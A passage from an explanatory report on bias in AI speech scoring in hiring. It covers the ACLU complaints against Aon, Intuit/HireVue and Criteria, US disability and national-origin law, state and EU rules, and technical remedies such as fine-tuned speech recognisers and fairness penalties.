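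On disability, the ACLU argued that ADEPT-15 measures traits that overlap with the diagnostic criteria for autism. The vidAssess-AI interview uses the same traits, so it could have the same problem even with a perfect transcript. The ACLU found only one precaution on disability in Aon's 166-page report, a review by outside lawyers. They had Aon remove or reword statements that mentioned "seeing", "speaking" or "hearing", for example by replacing "speaking" with "communicating". These changes may have helped disabled people who took the questionnaire, but someone who has difficulty speaking would still have to speak in a vidAssess-AI interview.

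In one case study, Aon had reported similar pass rates for candidates who did and did not disclose a disability. This is mildly reassuring, but the pass rate for autistic people or people who stutter could still be low, because the figure combines all disabilities. Some disabled candidates also don't tell employers about their condition.

The ACLU wanted the FTC to stop Aon's disputed marketing and pause sales of the tests until Aon fixed them. Aon told Legal Dive that its tests follow industry best practices and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. Neither the FTC nor the EEOC appears to have announced a decision. The EEOC may have acted without announcing it, because federal law bars the agency from making discrimination charges public.

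### D.K.'s work at Intuit

D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who communicates in American Sign Language and in English, which she speaks with a deaf accent. The following account comes from the complaint the ACLU filed on her behalf, and Intuit denies the allegations.

D.K. began seasonal work for Intuit in late 2019, helping customers with questions about its TurboTax software. She asked for CART, a service in which a trained captioner types what people say as they speak. Intuit refused, so she read automatic captions of what customers said and answered aloud, and they rated her well.

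She scored low only on the measure that relied on Intuit's script-checking software. After a meeting with her manager, she concluded that the software was not recognizing her speech correctly. Her supervisors said they could not make the measure more accurate. Intuit instead moved her from phone to chat support. She still earned a bonus every year.

In 2021, Intuit promoted D.K. to Tax Expert Lead, where she advised a team of about 400 associates by text message and video call. She held the job for three tax seasons, scored well on measures such as the number of cases she resolved, and was praised by supervisors for her communication. In 2023 she joined the company's Accessibility Team and warned its chair that Hirevue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. heard nothing more.

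### The interview and the rejection

After the 2023 tax season, D.K.'s manager, who was on the hiring team, encouraged her to apply for Seasonal Manager, the next level up. She applied in spring 2024, and on June 21 Intuit invited her to a one-way Hirevue interview. The invitation included an address for technical support but nothing about accommodations.

D.K. knew that Hirevue did not subtitle everything the recorded interviewer said, so she asked for CART. She didn't request a sign language interpreter, because those Intuit had provided before could not interpret complex tax concepts. She was afraid that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in Hirevue, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She instead used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words.

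The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions. Most concerned how she would handle a management problem, such as an employee who arrived late. She felt confident in her answers. On August 13, she learned from an automated message that Intuit had chosen other candidates.

On September 25, D.K. received an email with advice on her "application and interview approach", which was to give more concise and direct answers, project confidence and "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Florida, she called the last piece of advice "deeply offensive" to a Deaf woman.

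The ACLU, the ACLU of Colorado, Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on March 19, 2025. It alleged that both companies discriminated on the basis of disability and race.

### Did software score D.K.'s interview?

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint rested on "an inaccurate assumption" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. In the quoted statement, Intuit did not say whether AI scored the interview.

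The ACLU had inferred that AI scored D.K.'s interview. It explained that Hirevue's platform can score interviews automatically, and that transcripts "may be" scored by AI. The only evidence specific to her interview was the feedback email. Its return address and generic wording led her to believe that Hirevue's software had written it. But Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* says the email came from Intuit, and D.K. has referred to "the people interpreting the HireVue results". A recruiter using a template could also have written the generic advice.

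Public descriptions of the case can make the inference look more certain than it is. The headline of Public Justice's press release, *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), does not indicate that it was uncertain whether AI scoring was used at all.

The table separates what D.K. reports from experience from what the ACLU infers.

| Claim | Basis | Reply |
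|---|---|---|
| Software misheard D.K. on customer calls | D.K.'s account, including a meeting with her manager | Intuit's general denial |
| Intuit did not provide human captioning for the interview | D.K.'s account of an email exchange | Intuit says it accommodates all candidates |
| Hirevue offered no subtitles when she started | D.K.'s account | Hirevue's general denial |
| AI scored the interview | Inference from the product's features and the feedback email | Hirevue denies it; Intuit does not address it |
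| Her speech lowered her score | Inference from research on other speech recognition systems | Hirevue's denial that it used AI |
| Her low score for following scripts may have counted against her | Inference | Intuit's general denial |
| Intuit hired people who were not deaf or Indigenous | "Upon information and belief" | Intuit's general denial |

Even if AI did score the interview, we don't know how accurately it transcribed D.K.'s speech, though her transcript could settle this. Average error rates for deaf speakers are very high, and Intuit's software had trouble with her speech. But customers understood her well enough on the phone to rate her highly, and speech recognition does much better with deaf people whom listeners find easy to understand.

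If Friedman is right, the claim that Hirevue's AI misrecognized D.K.'s speech and lowered her score fails, but the captioning claim still stands. D.K. answered a dozen timed questions while reading captions that contained mistakes. An applicant who is unsure of the question may give a longer or less direct answer, which a reviewer could easily mistake for poor listening. Speech recognition errors in the captions could therefore have hurt her chances even if the software never processed her own voice.

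A human reviewer could also have marked her down for her accent or her way of communicating. The feedback suggests that her communication style counted against her, and the ACLU treats it as proof of that. But it doesn't prove that the feedback was about her deaf accent, since recruiters give hearing applicants the same advice about concise answers.

Intuit's records could show whether it bought automated scoring, who reviewed the interview and who wrote the email. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but by the time of the complaint Intuit had sent only a few documents.

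### What has happened to D.K.'s case since

Neither agency appears to have announced a decision. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that on September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close all disparate impact investigations by the end of the month. A disparate impact claim challenges a practice for its adverse effect on a group and doesn't require proof of intent. According to Seyfarth, the agency closed charges based only on this theory and sent the people who filed them letters allowing them to sue.

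The policy could affect D.K.'s race claim, which rests mainly on disparate impact, since the ACLU argues that Hirevue's technology works less well for Indigenous speakers. But in her claim about captions, she says that Intuit refused a specific request, which she can prove without showing how the software treats deaf people as a group. The memo also doesn't bind Colorado's agency. The policy may be a greater threat to the Aon charges, at least where they rely on racial gaps in average scores.

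Seyfarth notes that the EEOC has also cut many of its statisticians and labour economists. An agency needs such staff to test whether a vendor's scores are lower for one group, so applicants are now less likely to get evidence of such a gap from a federal investigation.

### The ACLU's complaint about Criteria

On October 6, 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. Their main target is Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism. If so, an employer who uses it before making a job offer may be conducting an illegal medical examination.

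Criteria's AI video interviews are a secondary target, along with its personality tests, cognitive test and software for supervising online tests. The ACLU says the AI tools can perform worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers. In its announcement, the ACLU gives no error rates for Criteria's software, describes no applicant whose interview went wrong, and doesn't explain whether the interviews score sound or only a transcript. For now, this part of the complaint is a reason to test the product for bias but isn't evidence of it.

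The argument about Emotify could matter more for voice scoring than the brief passage on video interviews does. Researchers use pauses, pitch and loudness to detect Parkinson's disease and depression, so a product that measured them in applicants might also reveal a medical condition. But the ACLU says Emotify's tasks closely resemble a diagnostic test, while an interview that happens to record pauses has a different purpose. The comparison would be stronger for software that inferred an applicant's mood or mental state from their voice.

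Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly, and the department has had the complaint for only two months. If the department investigates, it can demand Criteria's error rates and scores for different groups of applicants. It would also need to know which applicants have an accent or a disability, which employers often don't record.

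## When is it unlawful to score applicants on speech?

In the United States, an employer may score applicants' speech if the score measures a kind of speaking the job requires. The employer risks breaking the law if the score screens out disabled people or a national-origin group over speech that matters little to the job, or if the employer refuses a reasonable accommodation. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing claims about unintentional harm to a group, but applicants can still sue. The European Union bans software that infers applicants' emotions from their voices.

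### Disability claims

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers employers with at least 15 workers. It protects applicants who can do the essential parts of a job, with or without an accommodation.

The ADA bans selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under a neighbouring provision, a test given to an applicant with impaired speaking skills must measure what it claims to measure and not the impairment, unless it is meant to test speaking. A pause penalty inside a problem-solving score looks hard to defend under that provision, while a test of how clearly applicants explain a bill over the phone is easier to defend because it is meant to test speaking.

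Because the ADA protects "an individual", an applicant doesn't need to show that disabled people as a group pass the interview less often. The participant in Yawatkar and colleagues' study who paused for 77 seconds could have a claim against an employer whose model penalised pauses, even if most people who stutter passed. The best evidence would be that person's score with and without the penalty.

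Figures for each group of applicants are often unavailable. Federal contractors used to invite applicants to report a disability, but a rule published in August 2026 ended that practice, according to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (2026).

The ADA also requires employers to accommodate an applicant's known limitations unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Usually the applicant has to ask, as D.K. did when she requested captioning. But an applicant who doesn't know that software will score their pauses has little reason to ask for a different format.

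In May 2022 the EEOC published advice on how AI hiring tools could violate the ADA. The agency has since removed the advice, according to Seyfarth, but the ADA itself has not changed.

### Could voice analysis be a medical inquiry?

Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or require a medical examination, but it may ask whether the applicant can do specific tasks. EEOC guidance from 2000 describes a medical examination as a test that seeks information about someone's impairments or health. Factors in deciding whether a test qualifies include whether it is designed to reveal an impairment, whether a health professional interprets it, and whether it measures how someone performs a task or how their body responds to it.

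Under that guidance, timing a run is not a medical examination, but measuring the runner's heart rate afterwards may be. Counting words per minute resembles timing the run. Measuring jitter is closer to measuring heart rate, because jitter reflects how regularly the vocal folds vibrate. The analogy is imperfect, since an interview product may measure jitter only because it helped to predict raters' scores.

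In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a psychological test was a medical examination, even though the employer said it used the test only to measure personality traits. The test was designed partly to reveal mental illness, and it could hurt the employment prospects of people who had one. An employer's stated purpose alone therefore doesn't determine whether a test is a medical examination.

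Ordinary speech scoring probably isn't a medical examination, because its developers didn't design it to find impairments and recruiters don't see a diagnosis. The argument that a product is a medical examination would be much stronger if it infers depression, stress or cognitive decline, or was adapted from a clinical screening tool. For products in between, a court would have to decide how much weight to give to design and how much to effect. The ACLU's complaint about Criteria raises a similar question about a test of emotional intelligence.

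### When may an employer count an accent?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't mention accent, but courts recognise that penalising an accent can be national origin discrimination.

The leading case is *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii. Manuel Fragante had moved there from the Philippines at 60 and applied to be a clerk in the city's motor vehicle office. He scored highest of 721 people on the written exam. Two interviewers found his accent hard to understand, and he dropped to third place for two openings. The job involved answering questions from 200 to 300 people a day, many of them angry, at a counter and over the phone.

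Fragante lost, but the court held that an employer may base a decision on an accent only when the accent "interferes materially with job performance". It also urged trial judges to take "a very searching look" at employers who blame communication skills, because that excuse is easy to make.

The court's own review was not very searching. It accepted the interviewers' impression of Fragante's speech even though the trial judge had found that the interview lacked proper standards and the rating sheet was inadequate, and two expert witnesses had considered his speech comprehensible. The court did cite two cases in which employers had wrongly held an accent against someone. One involved a dental laboratory supervisor whose Filipino accent didn't affect his supervising, and the other involved a woman with a Polish accent whose command of English was well above average.

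Dimapasoc (2024) argues in *Presuming Disparate Treatment* that later courts have often deferred to employers too. Yili Tseng, a visiting professor from Taiwan, lost a claim against Florida A&M University after a magistrate judge reasoned that communication is essential to teaching. Harrison Igwe, a Nigerian-born director at the Salvation Army, lost his case because his supervisor believed his speech held him back. According to Dimapasoc, the court in Igwe's case did not examine how much communication the job required or whether unprejudiced listeners could understand him.

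Workers have a stronger case when an interviewer or manager has made a remark that suggests bias against accents. In *Iyoha v. Architect of the Capitol* (2019), an appeals court revived a claim partly because of evidence that an interviewer was biased against people with accents. In a case against FedEx, another appeals court treated a manager's comments about an employee's accent as direct evidence of discrimination, according to Plunkett Cooney's *Failure to Promote Employee Because His Accent Makes Him Difficult to Understand*.

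An applicant rejected by software has no such remark to cite, but might be able to cite the vendor's documents instead. If they show that the employer chose to score pronunciation, the employer would find it hard to deny that accent played a part in the rejection, and would need to show that the accent mattered to the job.

Under the EEOC's 2016 guidance, as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*, an employer has to prove that the job needs effective spoken English and that the person's accent materially interferes with their ability to communicate in it. Acceptable evidence includes documented mistakes at work, or assessments from several credible people who know both the person and the job, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *EEOC Issues Guidance Interpreting National Origin Discrimination* (2017). An automated pronunciation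 grade is neither of these, and although it may show that an accent is noticeable, the guidance distinguishes a merely noticeable accent from one that interferes with communication. The intelligibility test described earlier, with listeners who resemble the customers, would come much closer to meeting this standard.

An employer can also face a discrimination claim for giving second chances unevenly. West Customer Management Group rejected Derrick Roberts, a Jamaican applicant for a customer service job, over a "heavy accent". It invited applicants with other communication problems, such as speaking too softly, to reapply, but not Roberts. A judge let the case go to trial, and the jury found for the company. Dimapasoc proposes that courts presume discrimination when an employer makes allowances for most people who are equally hard to understand for other reasons, but not for people with accents.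 Courts have not adopted this presumption. It would suit automated interviews, where an employer might offer a retake to someone with a faulty microphone but reject someone whose accent produced an equally poor transcript.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Fragante sued for disparate treatment, which requires proof that the employer intended to discriminate. That is a poor fit for a model that has learned to penalise an accent without anyone wanting it to. A disparate impact claim fits better, because it concerns effects. Under Title VII, it has three stages:

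1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes adverse impact on a protected group.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that does less harm.

The four-fifths rule, a rough test for the first stage, is the source of the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact mentioned earlier. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, and compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate:

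impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose 30% of applicants born in the United States pass a scored interview and 15% of applicants born in India do. The ratio is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5, which is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Applicants born in India would need a pass rate of at least 24% to satisfy the rule.

The same ratio can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of applicants. If three of 20 people in the Indian group passed, two more passes would raise the ratio to 0.83. With the original three passes and 200 people in the other group, the gap in pass rates is about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and courts usually look for two or more. If both groups were ten times larger, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

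The earlier hypothetical pause penalty also produced pass rates of 30% for fluent applicants and 15% for applicants who stutter. The ratio is again 0.5, but the Uniform Guidelines don't apply to disability. A lawyer could use the ratio to illustrate the harm, but the ADA claim wouldn't depend on it, and even a ratio near 1 wouldn't protect the employer from that claim.

At the third stage, an obvious alternative to scoring sound is to score only the transcript. The evidence on job performance suggests that an employer would lose little accuracy by doing so. This argument helps an applicant whose accent or pauses lowered an acoustic score, but not a deaf applicant whose transcript is garbled. That applicant would need a human review or a different format.

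Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different pass marks, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore can't offset a harmful speech feature by adding points for one of these groups. Removing the feature for all applicants avoids this conflict.

### Where federal enforcement stands

The federal government turned against disparate impact claims in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. That September, the EEOC ordered the closure of charges based only on disparate impact. Workers who received letters allowing them to sue had 90 days to file in federal court (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges*, 2025), which is too little time for most people to assemble a statistical case against a hiring model.

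On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published a legal opinion that the EEOC had requested. It concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to take race into account. Under the opinion, an employer only needs to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The applicant must show that the practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

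The opinion places a much lighter burden on the employer than "business necessity" would. An employer might meet it by showing that a vendor's voice score slightly improved predictions. An applicant could still propose transcript-only scoring as an alternative. Proving causation would be harder, because applicants seldom know which features a model uses.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the opinion can't repeal it. Private lawsuits and state claims therefore continue, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer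 who stopped checking for adverse impact because of the opinion could still lose in court.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda gave November 2026 for the final decision and January 2027 for the effective date, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. Withdrawal would leave the statute in place but remove the standard method for showing that a test is valid, so employers would lose some protection too. Courts might still use the four-fifths rule for convenience.

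OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, but it kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. An interview score that failed this requirement would still be a problem for a federal agency.

The EEOC's agenda also included rescinding its 1980 national origin guidelines, which define discrimination to include unequal treatment because of the "linguistic characteristics of a national origin group". The Ninth Circuit cited that definition in Fragante's case. Rescinding the guidelines would weaken one argument for accent claims, but courts have recognised such claims under Title VII itself.

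EEOC lawsuits are unlikely to help many applicants. According to Littler (2026), the agency filed about 97 suits on substantive issues nationwide in the year to September 2026, across all types of discrimination. Claims about accommodation, medical inquiries and intentional discrimination don't depend on disparate impact, so the policy gives the EEOC no reason to drop them.

### State and city rules

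State and city rules differ in whether they ban discriminatory results, require disclosures to applicants, or require an audit. None of the four places below requires an audit that covers disability or accent.

| Place | Main duties | Required audit or report | Groups in the audit or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No discrimination through automated hiring systems; keep records for four years | None | Not applicable |
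| Colorado | From January 2027, notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and access to human review | None | Not applicable |
| Illinois | No AI use with discriminatory effects; notice; consent before AI analyses a video interview | Report to the state if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Race and ethnicity |
| New York City | Notice to applicants and a published audit summary | Independent audit every year | Sex, race and ethnicity |

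California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, are the most relevant to speech. They list analysis of an applicant's voice in an online interview among automated decision systems, and state that scoring tone of voice may discriminate by disability or national origin. An employer may need to offer an accommodation. Under the regulations, software can also carry out an unlawful medical inquiry. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how good the testing was and how they responded to the results.

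Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that required yearly impact assessments and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that drops both requirements. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, and D.K. filed her state complaint under it.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bans uses of AI in hiring that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, including disabled people. The state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain how the AI works and which characteristics it evaluates. If the software measures pauses, an honest explanation would give an applicant who stutters time to ask for another format. But the Act covers video interviews, so it may not apply to audio-only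 ones.

New York City has enforced its audit law since July 2023. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the overall median, then divides that by the highest group's share. If 55% of white applicants, the highest group, and 44% of Asian applicants score above the median, the ratio for Asian applicants is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though the result could become evidence in a lawsuit.

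Like the error rates by race that Hirevue publishes, the audit New York City requires could easily miss a penalty for accents, and it would not show how people who stutter score. The law applies only when software replaces or substantially assists a human decision, so employers have some room to decide that it doesn't cover them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

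### Can applicants sue the vendor?

The employer is usually responsible for its hiring decisions, even when it buys the software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's HR software.

Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated the traditional job of screening and rejecting applicants to its software. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person was involved. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet that an employer programs to sort applicants.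 She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and the case isn't about speech.

By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software scores interviews and automatically rejects applicants below a pass mark could be an agent. A vendor that only hosts recordings for recruiters to watch probably isn't. A transcription supplier is further removed because it doesn't decide anything about the applicant, though its errors may affect the decision. Hirevue and similar companies fall between these cases, depending on how much each employer relies on the score. Vendor liability matters most when many employers use the same product, because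 it could penalize an applicant's voice at each of them.

### The European Union's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month apply the ban to recruitment as well as to existing staff. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

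The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which include the voice and face. Software that infers from an applicant's tone that they are excited or ashamed would break it, but software that infers the same from a transcript would not. The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states, such as pain and fatigue, and from simple observations, such as noticing that someone is whispering. An employer may measure pauses or grade pronunciation under the ban if the software doesn't use them to infer an emotion. A score for "enthusiasm" based on the voice would be risky. "Confidence" is less clear, since it can mean a feeling or a style of speaking.

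Speech scoring that the ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover is still likely to be high-risk under the Act, which puts software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates in that category. Vendors will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, document the system and design it for human oversight. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants about its use. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The postponement doesn't affect the ban. American vendors will have to comply when they sell to employers in the EU.

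## Which remedies work, and for whom?

Scoring only the transcript protects applicants whose speech sounds different but whose words the software transcribes correctly. Applicants whose words it gets wrong need better speech recognition, a person to correct or review the transcript, or another way to answer. Speech recognition has improved markedly for people with Parkinson's disease and some similar conditions, but there is little evidence of progress for deaf speakers. Statistical corrections and audits help only groups that appear in an employer's records, and people with speech disabilities seldom do. Many of them therefore depend on accommodations, which few applicants request.

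### Removing audio features

A vendor that stops scoring pitch, pauses and pronunciation helps every affected applicant, and nobody has to disclose anything. Accuracy would probably fall only slightly, because voice seems to add little to predictions of job performance. The vendor has to drop all the audio features together, because if it drops only pause length, for example, speech rate can serve as a proxy for it.

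This does not fix transcription errors, and it does not cover sound that the employer scores through another product, such as the English grade in Hirevue's AI Interviewer. Live interviews also need a way to stop the software from cutting applicants off when they pause, such as a button that lets them end their turn.

### Recognisers trained on atypical speech

Developers can fine-tune a recogniser by continuing its training on recordings of speech it handles badly. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to do this. The data came from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or the effects of a stroke. Teams trained their systems on some of these speakers, and the organisers tested the systems on others, using only sentences absent from the training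 data. Twelve of the 22 teams beat the baseline, an unmodified version of Whisper.

Other projects were narrower. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* adapted Whisper to one man using 765 recorded sentences. *STEAMROLLER* fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on stuttered English, and *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) fine-tuned recognisers on British accents for banking assistants. The table gives the word error rates.

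| Speech | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five conditions, new speakers (Zheng and colleagues) | 17.8% | 8.1% |
| One man with a speech disability (*DIY Customized Speech Recognition*) | 49.2% | 17.0% |
| Stuttered English (*STEAMROLLER*) | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| British accents (*Mind the Accent Gap*) | 18.2% | 16.1% |

The 8.1% result slightly overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the winning team started from a different recogniser, NVIDIA's Parakeet. A team that fine-tuned the baseline version of Whisper and added steps to suppress invented text reached 10.5%, which is still a large improvement.

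Error rates also varied widely between speakers. For people with Parkinson's, the winning system's error rate averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so it must still have done badly on some of them. People with Parkinson's supplied about three quarters of the speech, and the test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for separate results. The organisers did not specifically recruit deaf people or people who stutter, although seven speakers produced very long runs of stuttering.

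A second competition gave similarly encouraging results. The system in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 15.3% for the baseline. (Character error rates tend to be lower than word error rates, so these figures aren't comparable with the table.) Among new speakers, fine-tuning helped most with those whose speech an ordinary recogniser transcribed least accurately. But the error rate was 2.6% on sentences used in training and 6.4% on new ones, and interview answers are nearly always new. The live version ran on ordinary processors with a delay of about 0.9 seconds, so speed is not a good reason for vendors to avoid such systems.

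Training a recogniser on one person's voice also works well. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber and Kernahan (2026) reduced Whisper's error rate for one dysarthric speaker to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings, and to 9.7% with all of the about 100 hours they had collected. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) notes that needing recordings from each speaker limits universal access. Few people would record 765 sentences for one job application. But an applicant who already has a personal recogniser could use it to produce the transcript, if the employer would accept that.

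The way a recogniser processes audio can affect differences between accents more than fine-tuning does. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, fine-tuning narrowed the difference between the best- and worst-served accents from 2.3 points to 1.5. Another recogniser in the same test, Qwen3-ASR, got 11% of Scottish speakers' words wrong when processing whole recordings and 22% when processing them in chunks. Its error rates for the other accents rose by only one to three points. A vendor that switches from recorded to live interviews should therefore test its recogniser again.

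Developers can also train a recogniser to reduce accuracy gaps between accents as well as total errors. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) found improvements for most second-language accents, but Urdu and Indian English remained difficult for one of the two recognisers tested.

Where real recordings are scarce, synthetic ones may help. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) trained Whisper on artificial stutters, which improved its transcripts of stuttered speech without worsening those of fluent speech. However, *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that artificial accents may miss much of the variety among real speakers. The same is probably true of artificial stutters.

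The evidence is thinnest for deaf speakers. *EvolveCaptions* relies on people working together during a live conversation, which a one-way interview doesn't allow.

None of these projects measured interview scores. Reducing word error rate from 49% to 17% could turn an unusable answer into one that a model can score, but reducing it from 18% to 16% may change very few scores, since scattered errors seem to matter little.

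### Multipenalty optimisation

A developer can also train the scoring model to avoid score gaps between groups. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) introduced multipenalty optimisation, which Hirevue uses in its scored interviews. All five authors worked for Hirevue. Their data came from recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organisation, which hired 13,518 of them and later rated their teaching.

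The model used 16,285 variables from each applicant's transcript, most of which recorded whether the applicant had said a particular word. Training looks for the variable weights that minimise this total:

total cost = prediction error + α × size of weights + β × group gaps

The developer chooses α and β, and the computer calculates the three parts as follows:

1. For the prediction error, it subtracts each teacher's predicted rating from the actual one, squares the difference and adds up the results.
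2. For the size of the weights, it squares every weight and adds them up. This discourages the model from relying on quirks of the training data.
3. For the group gaps, it subtracts the overall average prediction from each group's average, squares the difference and adds up the results.

Suppose the overall average prediction is 3.0, with women averaging 3.2 and men 2.8. The third part, the penalty, is then 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Halving the gap reduces the penalty to 0.02. When β is zero, the gap has no effect on the model. As β rises, the model puts less weight on words that widen gaps and more on words that narrow them, as long as this reduces the weighted penalty by more than it increases prediction error.

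The next table shows the results on applicants whom the researchers had kept out of training. The gaps are in standard deviations.

| Method | Correlation with teaching ratings | Black–white gap | Gap between under-40s and older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | .556 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| β = 1 | .521 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| β = 100 | .482 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Deleting 4,000 variables instead | .418 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

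If scores followed a bell curve and half of white applicants passed, about 27% of Black applicants would pass without the penalty and 48% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy would fall modestly, with the chance of picking the better-rated of two random teachers dropping from about 69% to 66%. Deleting variables reduces accuracy more because it discards all the information in a word, while the penalty can just reduce the word's weight.

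Whether that loss matters depends on how accurate the ratings were. The organisation rated Black teachers 0.44 standard deviations lower than white teachers on average. If prejudice caused that gap, the penalty removes an error. If a difference in teaching caused it, the model now predicts ratings that are too high for one group and too low for the other. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the cause, which they can't determine from their data.

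The penalty also requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. Rottman and colleagues used software that inferred gender, ethnicity and age from applicants' names and a still image from the video. The software couldn't classify about 7% of applicants, who then didn't count towards the penalty. Software like this can't detect a stutter from a still image, and an applicant's name is a poor guide to their accent.

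The formula has no term for stuttering if stuttering isn't labelled. Suppose 1% of the people in every labelled group stutter, and the model scores them half a point too low. Each group's average falls by the same 0.005 points, so the penalty remains zero however high the developer sets β.

A vendor could fill this gap by recruiting people who stutter to record interviews. The penalty requires their transcripts and group labels but not their job performance, so the vendor wouldn't have to wait for anyone to hire them. Their answers would need to be about as good as other applicants', or the model would correct for a difference in answer quality instead of speech. Because the penalty would apply to the group's average score, people with the most severe stutters could still score far too low even if the average looked fine. Adjusting the model's weights also can't recover words that are missing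 from a transcript.

### Why audits miss disability

Audits suffer from the same lack of labels, and from small numbers. Suppose 30% of fluent applicants pass an interview and only 24% of applicants who stutter do, a ratio of exactly four-fifths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an audit needs roughly this many applicants who stutter:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.24 × 0.76 / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 400

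The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that fluent applicants far outnumber those who stutter. If 1% of applicants stutter, the employer needs about 40,000 applicants, or 80,000 if only half of those who stutter say so.

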